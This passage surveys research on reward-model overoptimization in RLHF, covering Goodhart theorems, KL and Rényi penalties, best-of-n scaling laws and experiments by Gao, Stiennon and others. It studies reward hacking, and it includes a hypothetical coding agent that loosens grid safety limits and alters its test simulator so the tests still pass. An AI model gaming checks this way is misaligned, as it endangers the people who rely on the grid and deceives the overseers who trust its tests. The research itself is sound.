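Even if only a limited number of states have corrupt rewards, agents that use Bayesian reasoning to allow for corruption can have nearly the maximum regret. Choosing at random among high-reward states can be safer than picking the state with the highest reward, provided that high-reward states with accurate rewards greatly outnumber those with corrupt ones.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

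A geometric argument in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also explains why quality can rise at first and then fall. In the same space of visit frequencies, the possible policies in a finite world fill a solid with flat faces. Suppose training starts inside this solid and moves in whichever direction raises the score fastest. At first it can follow the score arrow exactly, so quality must also rise if the angle θ between score and quality is less than 90°.

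Eventually the path hits a face, where some action's frequency has reached zero. Training must then follow the face in whichever direction raises the score most. This new direction may lower quality, and each further face the path hits brings the same risk. Something similar happened in the worked example once few fair answers were left.

The researchers tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random worlds with up to 512 states. They generated pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make scores of varying accuracy. True reward fell at some stage in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. The percentage is weak evidence about learned judges, because their errors are not random blends and the policies trained against them are too large for exact optimization.

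Their stopping rule follows from the same picture. Let φ be the angle between the score arrow and the direction in which training is currently moving. The angle between that direction and quality is at most θ + φ, so quality cannot fall while θ + φ is 90° or less. In terms of quantities a developer could measure, training should stop once

gain in score / distance moved < sin θ × (length of the score arrow)

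If θ is at most 30°, sin θ is at most 0.5, and training should stop when the score's increase per unit of distance moved falls below half its initial rate. Past that point, at least one true reward consistent with the bound on the angle would start to fall.

The rule prevented a decline in every simulation. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world, because it stops at the earliest point where a decline is *possible*. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. If the developer underestimates θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

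For language models, the main obstacle is θ. When a policy answers a single prompt, cos θ is the correlation between score and quality with every possible answer weighted equally. Nearly all token sequences are gibberish, so this correlation is almost no guide to how well a judge grades plausible text. In the worked example, score and quality had a correlation of 0.65 across the starting policy's outputs, but the angle between them is about 122° because exploits make up a third of all possible answers and only 2% of those outputs. The geometry explains how a decline can happen, but it doesn't give a usable stopping point for RLHF.

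### Good fit, bad policy

Developers normally check a judge by measuring its accuracy on comparisons like those in its training data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that high accuracy on this test does not guarantee a good policy. The paper assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Under these assumptions, the standard method for fitting a reward model estimates the weights with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

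But that guarantee measures error only in the directions the data cover. If very few comparisons involve a feature, its weight can be badly wrong with little effect on the measured error. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring output can then choose an output that the data barely cover. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which this policy's quality stays at least 0.1 below the optimum on average, however many comparisons developers collect.

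A pessimistic judge, which marks down outputs poorly represented in the data, avoids the problem. The policy's shortfall then also shrinks as roughly 1/√n, provided the comparisons adequately cover good outputs. So even within this theorem, not every learned judge fails this way. The failure result is a worst case that assumes the policy fully maximizes the judge's score. In practice, the damage depends on how much training increases the frequency of poorly covered outputs.

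More data cannot help if the judge is trained on a wrong assumption about what people's choices mean. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states, which we can call a waiting room, a chore and a prize. Waiting earns nothing, the chore loses one point, and the prize earns much more than one point. The policy has to do the chore to reach the prize, after which it returns to the waiting room and usually stays there a long time.

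Suppose the prize is worth 20 points and the chance of leaving the waiting room is 1% per step. A full cycle takes about 102 steps, so the best policy earns (20 − 1)/102, or 0.19 points per step. Now suppose the score wrongly gives the chore +1 because it leads to the prize. Completing the cycle scores 21/102, or 0.21 per step, but staying at the chore forever scores 1 per step. A policy that maximizes the score therefore never leaves the chore, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this world.

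RLHF can produce this mistake. If people compare short clips of behaviour, they may prefer the one that ends at the chore because the prize is near. The standard method treats that preference as evidence that the chore itself is rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single moves from the same state, the learned reward equals each state's long-run value instead of its immediate reward. In the three-state world, a policy that maximizes the learned reward stays at the chore whenever the prize exceeds a modest threshold, which is about 1.01 points if the chance of leaving the waiting room is 1%.

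Graders in the early Atari experiments saw very short clips, which encourages this kind of judgment. Someone grading a complete answer to a single question has less reason to reward it for looking promising, so the problem matters more for long tasks in which people or models grade partial progress. The severe failure also requires that the policy can stay at the intermediate step and can only rarely reach the goal.

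### When a very capable optimizer does worse than an ignorant one

In these results, the policy's ability to influence the world is fixed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens as that ability grows. It studies *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the policy brought them about, unlike objectives that reward a system for imitating human actions. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they also leave the choice of method to the policy.

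Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. *Contemporary value* is the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the world or what the designer wants. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. *Primordial value* is the best average result from a policy that knows the world perfectly but maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot doing this might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The theory assumes that primordial value is much lower than contemporary value, and calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

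The question is then how much the score must reveal about true quality to keep performance above the threshold. The paper measures this by *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing one quantity provides about another. It is also a lower limit on the length of any fixed-length message from which a system could construct the score. The main theorem is that a safe score must satisfy

mutual information ≥ (1/p) × D(threshold ‖ primordial value + σ/2)

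Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable policy could bring about any one specified outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose chances of heads are the two numbers in brackets, and σ is the standard deviation of performance under an unrelated reward.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer fixes the score before knowing which outcomes are possible. If each outcome is possible in only one world in a million, the score must correctly pick out about a million safe outcomes so that at least one is likely to be possible. If the threshold equals contemporary value and the score contains less information than the bound requires, the capable optimizer does worse on average than a policy with no information.

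The paper illustrates this with a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its score rewards having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not have done this much harm. A designer could forbid this trick after seeing it, but the paper argues that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

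The amount of information the bound requires depends on its inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for the second number, and p of one in a billion, D is about 2.3 bits, so a safe score needs about 2.3 billion bits of information. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings supplied at most about 610,000 bits, since a ranking of nine outputs contains at most 18.5. But a reward model starts out as a language model, which has already learned a great deal about human wishes from ordinary text. One with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each could hold up to 112 billion bits, many times what this example requires.

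Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. This overstates the problem unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Fully describing one particular outcome might take terabytes, but if one outcome in a million is safe, finding a safe one takes only about 20 bits.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second version allows a judge to generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The paper argues that p could stay tiny if the outcomes in each group are either all possible or all impossible. This is hard to believe for broad groups, because a capable agent could almost always find some way to keep the lights on, which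 would make p for that group close to 1 and the requirement only a few bits.

The theorem also assumes an extreme optimizer, one that knows how the world works and finds the policy with the highest possible score under a fixed scoring method. The paper notes that systems trained for a limited time and then frozen do not explicitly optimize an objective in this way, and it suggests that continually updating the score from human feedback could reduce the danger. For an idealized optimizer, and under strong assumptions about human preferences, the theorem supports the claim that harm eventually outweighs benefit, but it does not show that ordinary training reaches that point.

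Limiting the optimizer can reverse the outcome. In the paper's "Goldilocks' Law", a KL penalty keeps the system close to the best uninformed policies. No matter how few bits the score is allowed to contain, some score and some strength of search together beat contemporary value. The only other condition is that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others.

The proof builds a suitable score by shrinking true quality and adding independent noise. Quality then initially rises at a rate proportional to its variance among the starting policies, so a small amount of search must help. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement, which could be tiny, or the best point to stop searching. It also does not apply to every score. If a judge's errors make worse outcomes score higher among the starting policies, even a small amount of search lowers quality.

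## Theorems on how much search a learned judge can bear

Some theorems assume more than Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law does about how quality varies among a policy's outputs, and can therefore quantify the possible gain from search.

### The most that search can gain

Suppose true quality Q has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the starting policy. Take any positive number t, and imagine training on a score of t(Q − μ) with a penalty strength of 1. The exact solution to that problem shows that no policy can make its average score minus its KL divergence larger than

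log E₀[exp(t(Q − μ))] = t²σ²/2

where E₀ is the average under the starting policy. A policy that has moved K nats therefore satisfies t × gain − K ≤ t²σ²/2, where the gain is the rise in mean quality. Rearranging gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ. The result is

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

Best-of-1,000 sampling moves a policy by about 5.9 nats, so it can raise mean quality by at most 3.4σ. With a perfect judge, it gains about 3.2σ. Ideal reinforcement learning reaches the limit exactly, because reweighting normally distributed quality Q by exp(βQ) raises its mean by βσ² and moves the policy by β²σ²/2 nats.

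The derivation does not use the judge's score, so the limit is the same for a perfect judge and a worthless one. The same argument applied to −Q shows that a policy that has moved K nats cannot have lost more than σ√(2K) in mean quality. Because the limit grows with the square root of K, doubling it takes four times as many nats, which for best-of-n means increasing n from 1,000 to about 50 billion.

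*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound for any distribution with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and points out that no training algorithm can exceed it. Somewhat heavier tails raise the limit to σ√(2K) + cK, where c depends on the tail.

Mroueh also derives a limit on the gain in true quality under an imperfect judge, assuming that the judge overrates the outputs of an ideally trained policy by an amount that grows at least in proportion to that policy's divergence. The limit is a square-root term minus a term proportional to the divergence, which resembles the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to their experiments. But the decline follows directly from the assumed growth in overrating, so the theorem does not explain why overrating would grow.

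### How much the comparisons can support

A judge fitted to very few comparisons cannot identify the best outputs, however much the policy searches. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) combines in one formula this limit and the limit set by the amount of search.

Their model contains a fixed list of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed quality. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which the developers choose without knowing the responses' quality or the prompts to come. The policy then sees the comparisons and a prompt, and picks a relevant response. It may move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about quality. Under these conditions,

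gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K term is the earlier bound, and the other term comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even with access to their exact quality, a policy could do no better than pick the best one. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of falling back on a response that nobody compared.

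If 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt, the formula gives:

| Comparisons | Relevant compared responses | Limit on gain | Search needed to reach the data limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.5σ | 3.0 nats, about best-of-56 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats, about best-of-5,400 |

A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 1.4σ. Searching harder than the amount in the last column does not raise the limit. The theorem is compatible with quality levelling off there and does not predict a fall.

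Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. In their construction, annotators rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. As data and search grow, the gain approaches at least σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The factor of √2 arises because log √M is half of log M. The same result holds if annotators make random errors according to the Bradley-Terry model, but it then requires more data.

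At realistic sizes, the two limits can be much further apart. With p at 0.01, the guarantee requires at least 80,000 comparisons. With 100,000, the construction ranks 447 responses, of which only four or five are relevant to a typical prompt. The best of these is about 1σ above average, far below the limit of 3.9σ. A different choice of pairs might do better.

The most important assumption in this model is independence, which means that learning that one response is good reveals nothing about any other. Developers, however, train reward models to generalize to text nobody has compared. The model here represents generalization only through p, which nobody knows how to measure for a real system, and leaves out what a judge had already learned from ordinary text. The numbers in the table are therefore illustrations, but experiments can test the prediction that the best achievable gain grows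 like √(log M).

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested it using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and arranged them in 300 pairs per prompt, which the gold judge labeled with preferences. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

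To measure the gain, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For each judge, they recorded the highest mean gold score at any n. They then fitted a + b × f(M) to the results from ten judges trained on different amounts of data, trying four functions f. For the smallest judge, trained on labels without noise, R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The results barely changed when they reweighted the samples exponentially instead of using best-of-n.

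These fits are strong evidence that the gain grows slowly with data, but much weaker evidence for the square root, because log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 over the experiment. Across that range, √(log M) differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise. The team's statistical tests distinguished the two formulas for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter judges with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest judge.

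Label noise made the two fits even harder to tell apart. The team simulated annotator error by drawing preferences from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest judge, log M then fitted best-of-n slightly better than √(log M), with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, √(log M) fitted better, with an R² of 0.963 against 0.957. Aouad and colleagues suggest that when labels are noisy, it takes more data for the predicted pattern to become clear.

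The experiment measures what a developer could achieve by stopping at the best moment, which could be identified only with the gold judge. It also involved no reinforcement learning. Both methods chose among outputs sampled from the starting policy, so neither could find an exploit that was missing from the 8,192 samples.

### A judge that search does not mislead on average

The proof of the lower limit uses a judge that is an exception to the claim that search defeats any judge. This judge scores each response by its *posterior mean*, which is its expected quality given all the comparisons and a correct prior distribution of quality.

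Call the comparisons T, the set of relevant responses A, and the quality of response i Rᵢ. The score of response i is E[Rᵢ | T]. A policy that knows only T and A picks response i with probability π(i | T, A). For any given T and A,

mean quality = Σ π(i | T, A) × E[Rᵢ | T, A] = Σ π(i | T, A) × E[Rᵢ | T] = mean score

The first step holds because the policy's only information about quality is T and A, so its choice can depend on quality only through them. The second holds because the prompt carries no information about quality. K does not appear anywhere, so the policy's average score equals its average true quality however hard it searches, and maximizing one maximizes the other.

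A simple example shows how a judge that scores outputs by posterior mean avoids favoring an output just because its measurement is noisy. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge has one noisy measurement of each of two outputs. The first measures 4 with a noise variance of 3, and the second measures 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. Search on the raw measurements picks the first output. The posterior means are 4 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1.0 and 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, so search on the posterior means picks the second, which has the higher expected quality.

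The guarantee holds only on average, so individual outputs can still score well above their true quality as long as others score below theirs. The average also covers all the worlds that the prior allows, so the judge may be systematically wrong in the actual one. A posterior-mean judge with almost no data gives nearly every output the same score, so it is safe to optimize against but useless for choosing among them.

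The guarantee also fails if the policy has information about quality that the judge's data do not contain. For example, a language model that can detect proof errors the comparisons do not reveal could learn to produce exactly the wrong proofs that score well. Language models acquire a great deal of knowledge from ordinary text, so it is hard to ensure that they have no such information.

Developers fit reward models only to make the observed choices probable, so the models do not compute posterior means. Suppose an annotator compares two outputs once, without error, and the outputs' qualities are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior means are about 0.56 for the winner and −0.56 for the loser. The standard method has no finite solution, because widening the gap between the two scores always makes the observed choice more probable. In practice the gap depends on the learning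 rate and on when training stops. Aouad and colleagues trained their own judges this way, so their experiment does not test the exception.

Computing a posterior mean would require averaging over every scoring function that fits the data, weighted by its prior plausibility. Nobody has a correct prior for human judgments of text, and the Bradley-Terry model only approximates how people choose. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that the standard pipeline uses a single fixed score for each output and discards the uncertainty around it. Training several judges gives a rough estimate of that uncertainty, but the judges may share errors.

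A developer with the right probabilities could still combine them badly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* examines one common probabilistic interpretation of reinforcement learning, which averages exp(r/β) instead of r. An output whose reward is equally likely to be 0 or −2 has a mean reward of −1, but with β at 1 this method values it at about −0.57. Search would then favour outputs because their quality is uncertain.

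### When a KL penalty protects true quality

Kwa and colleagues investigate when a KL penalty can limit the damage from a judge's errors.

In the favourable case, quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. The best policy's mean quality then grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. This extends the earlier calculation for normal noise to a much wider range of distributions.

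Heavy-tailed errors can produce the opposite result. If they make the score heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target score and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy beats the target while staying within that divergence. The trick is to make extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more common. Suppose the probability of a score above s is s⁻³. A policy can raise its mean score by at least ten points by producing outputs that score above s with probability 10/s:

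| s | Probability at the start | New probability | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 nats | 11.5 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 18.4 nats |

The more extreme the exploit, the less KL divergence the policy needs. If the score had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, a ten-point gain would require at least 50 nats.

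True quality barely changes. If quality is normally distributed, a move of 0.0003 nats can change its mean by at most about 0.02σ. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although quality does not collapse. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Turner's objection applies, since no training run will sample an output that appears once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With an ordinary penalty, they think the score and the divergence will more likely both keep growing, so quality could grow too. They worry more about a fixed cap on divergence. Once the score is large, a policy under a cap can raise it further by making its exploits more extreme and letting its ordinary answers get worse.

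Giving the judge a maximum score avoids the problem but can distort the goal. If developers limited a stock-trading system's reward to a fixed range, the system would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Another option is to measure divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, which is log(Σ π(y)^α × π₀(y)^(1−α)) / (α − 1). Orders above 1 heavily penalize any output whose probability has increased many times over. In the table, the more extreme exploit has a larger divergence at order 2 instead of a smaller one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting this divergence limits how much the score can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, but this does not guarantee that quality improves.

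They tested the idea by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. A stronger reward model served as the gold judge. Under a KL penalty the gold score rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties it generally rose and levelled off. But the penalty had the same weight in every run, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the added stability may come from a stricter penalty.

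### The tails of real reward models

Whether these results matter in practice depends on how real judges' errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 outputs from Llama 2-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores from a smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, also looked approximately normal on random token strings, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores, such as normally distributed ones, suggest light-tailed errors, although the two could differ in unusual cases.

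Zhang and colleagues likewise report that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. But in another experiment, they trained a policy under a KL penalty to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which received the policy's token IDs directly, without the prompt. During training, the scores developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, and an outside judge's ratings rose and then fell. Normal training gives a policy less freedom, but the result shows that tails measured before training may not describe the scores a trained policy receives.

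Rare outputs are also hard to measure. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-n depends almost entirely on the top 1/n of outputs by score. A defect that affects only the top 0.01% has little effect at n = 100 but can dominate at n = 10,000, so no test on a finite sample can rule out a decline under stronger search.

Search can lower quality even when a judge's errors have light tails, if those errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence is why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can choose worse outputs than random choice when errors are normally distributed but vary most among poor outputs.

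Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for tasks where every answer is right or wrong. Let correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls towards zero. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

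n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If correct answers lead by one point and σ_c = 1, this is about 7 when σ_w = 1.5 and about 270,000 when σ_w = 1.2. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether a developer ever encounters the problem.

Yano and colleagues then used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This is the dangerous combination, though whether it matters at any practical n depends on the size of the difference.

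*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as search gets stronger: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. The list includes steady improvement even though one of the paper's theorems is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

Steady improvement also seems to be common at small n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In one, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. In three others, including one with a 340-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy began falling with the first extra sample, for total losses of 7.6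 to 17.1 points.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the upper tail of scores is for each prompt from the highest-scoring responses, without needing to know which are correct. However, Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores was a poor guide to which combinations would benefit from a limit on n. It achieved 0.355 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two tests that require labelled answers did much better. Measuring how often the judge ranked a correct answer above a wrong one achieved 0.972, and checking the accuracy of the top-scoring answers directly achieved 0.983.

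## Experiments with a reward model in place of human judgment

To find where quality peaks for a real judge, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly as search gets stronger, which is expensive when people do the measuring. If people prefer a policy's outputs to reference answers about 60% of the time, estimating that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,400 comparisons. A curve with 25 such points takes about 60,000.

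### Summaries rated by people

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a small version of this experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Their whole dataset held 64,832 comparisons, and labelers spent thousands of hours on the training set.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained several policies against one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the strength of the KL penalty to control how far each policy was optimized. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the original posters. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

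One policy, about 250 nats from its starting point, repeated the same odd phrases across unrelated posts. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a work computer and an interest in gymnastics all include the phrase "stubbornly postponees", and many of its summaries end with "pls halp", though they give the rough gist of each post. The policies behind the main results had moved only 14 and 18 nats. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, so training at these settings was clearly worthwhile.

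The team also ran best-of-n with n up to 2,048, using reward models and ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Under ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and at a much lower level. A learned judge can therefore remain useful under more search than a simple fixed formula.

Stiennon and colleagues' agreement figures show how hard it is to tell when a judge is failing. Their largest reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries written by a model that had only imitated human summaries, but on 62.3% of pairs written by a policy after reinforcement learning. Labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, so the reward model's agreement probably dropped because the second set of pairs was harder to judge, not because the model became less accurate as the policy changed.

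### A gold judge and two laws

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against each of the smaller models and recorded the gold score, shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero.

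As search got stronger, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small judge's score kept rising. Two simple formulas fit the gold curves well. Both use d = √KL, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root behaves like a distance.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
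| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Here α and β are constants fitted to each judge, and β no longer means the strength of a penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how fast the judge's errors reduce that improvement. The peak is where the curve's slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1.

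Under the best-of-n law, the gain disappears at twice the peak distance, or four times the peak KL (last row of the table). If quality peaks at 4 nats, where n is about 150, best-of-n falls back to the starting level only at 16 nats, where n is about 24 million. No developer will sample that much. A weak judge whose peak comes at 1 nat, or n = 6, is more dangerous, because n = 150 is then enough to erase the gain. Under the reinforcement-learning law, the gain lasts until about 7.4 times the peak KL, but a long training run can reach that point.

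Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different curves, and neither follows from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small changes, since its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. They tried versions without this defect, but those predicted unseen data less well or needed an extra constant.

The team chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the law's prediction. Sixty times as many samples increased d only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, the team fitted the law to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test than the best-of-n one because they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula.

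The formula's shape implies that quality will eventually fall for any positive β, however good the judge, but experiments can't confirm this beyond the range they measure. Some imperfect judges are also harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every output's true quality and so still ranks outputs perfectly.

The laws also describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 chose one about potholes, which scored 0.55.

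### What moves the peak

Larger judges could be optimized against further before the gold score began to fall. With the data and the policy held fixed, both constants in the best-of-n law changed smoothly with the judge's size. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted judges of every size, and only β fell as judges grew. The formula makes the position of the peak very sensitive to β. If a 14% cut in β raises α/β from 3 to 3.5, the peak moves from about 55 nats to 148 and the gold score there rises by 41%.

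More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, judges of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues addressed this in 2026 with the law described earlier.

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small judge. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score, which measures how far the policy is exploiting the judge, was also nearly the same. This was surprising, since one might expect a more capable policy to find a judge's weaknesses sooner. The result is somewhat reassuring,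 but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same quality, and also moved the policy further before quality fell. Much of that movement may be unrelated to the score, since a policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither judge's score. When the team plotted the gold score against the small judge's score instead of against KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at equal average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

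### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy settled closer to its starting point, but its gold score was the same as an unpenalized run's at that distance. The penalty therefore had the same effect on quality as stopping early. It also raised the small judge's score at each distance without raising the gold score, so the additional score was all error.

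This weakens the idea that a KL penalty steers a policy towards real improvements. A penalty can still prevent a collapse by stopping the policy before it moves too far, but the developer has to choose the penalty's strength without seeing the gold curve. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings. They also noted that their algorithm already limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

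A later experiment suggests that no single KL limit is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the usual KL penalty with a method that rewards the policy for varied outputs. Under that method, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimized severely at KL values that 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached without immediate collapse. With a well-tuned KL penalty, the largest policy trained stably and its KL stayed low.

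### The same curve without a separate judge

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes the exact solution to the penalized training problem and solves it for the score. With β once more as the penalty strength, this gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy to maximize the probability it assigns to people's choices. The policy therefore serves as its own judge, and an output's implicit score depends on how much more probable training has made it.

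In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on the same Reddit summarization task. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones. Win rates typically rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model. Under weak penalties, most runs of the largest model performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

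Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d (the square root of KL), which is the form of their best-of-n law, did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which law describes it.

The smallest model's performance began to decline almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. In DPO, a larger policy is also a larger judge, and in both studies larger judges allowed more search before performance declined. The result therefore need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters.

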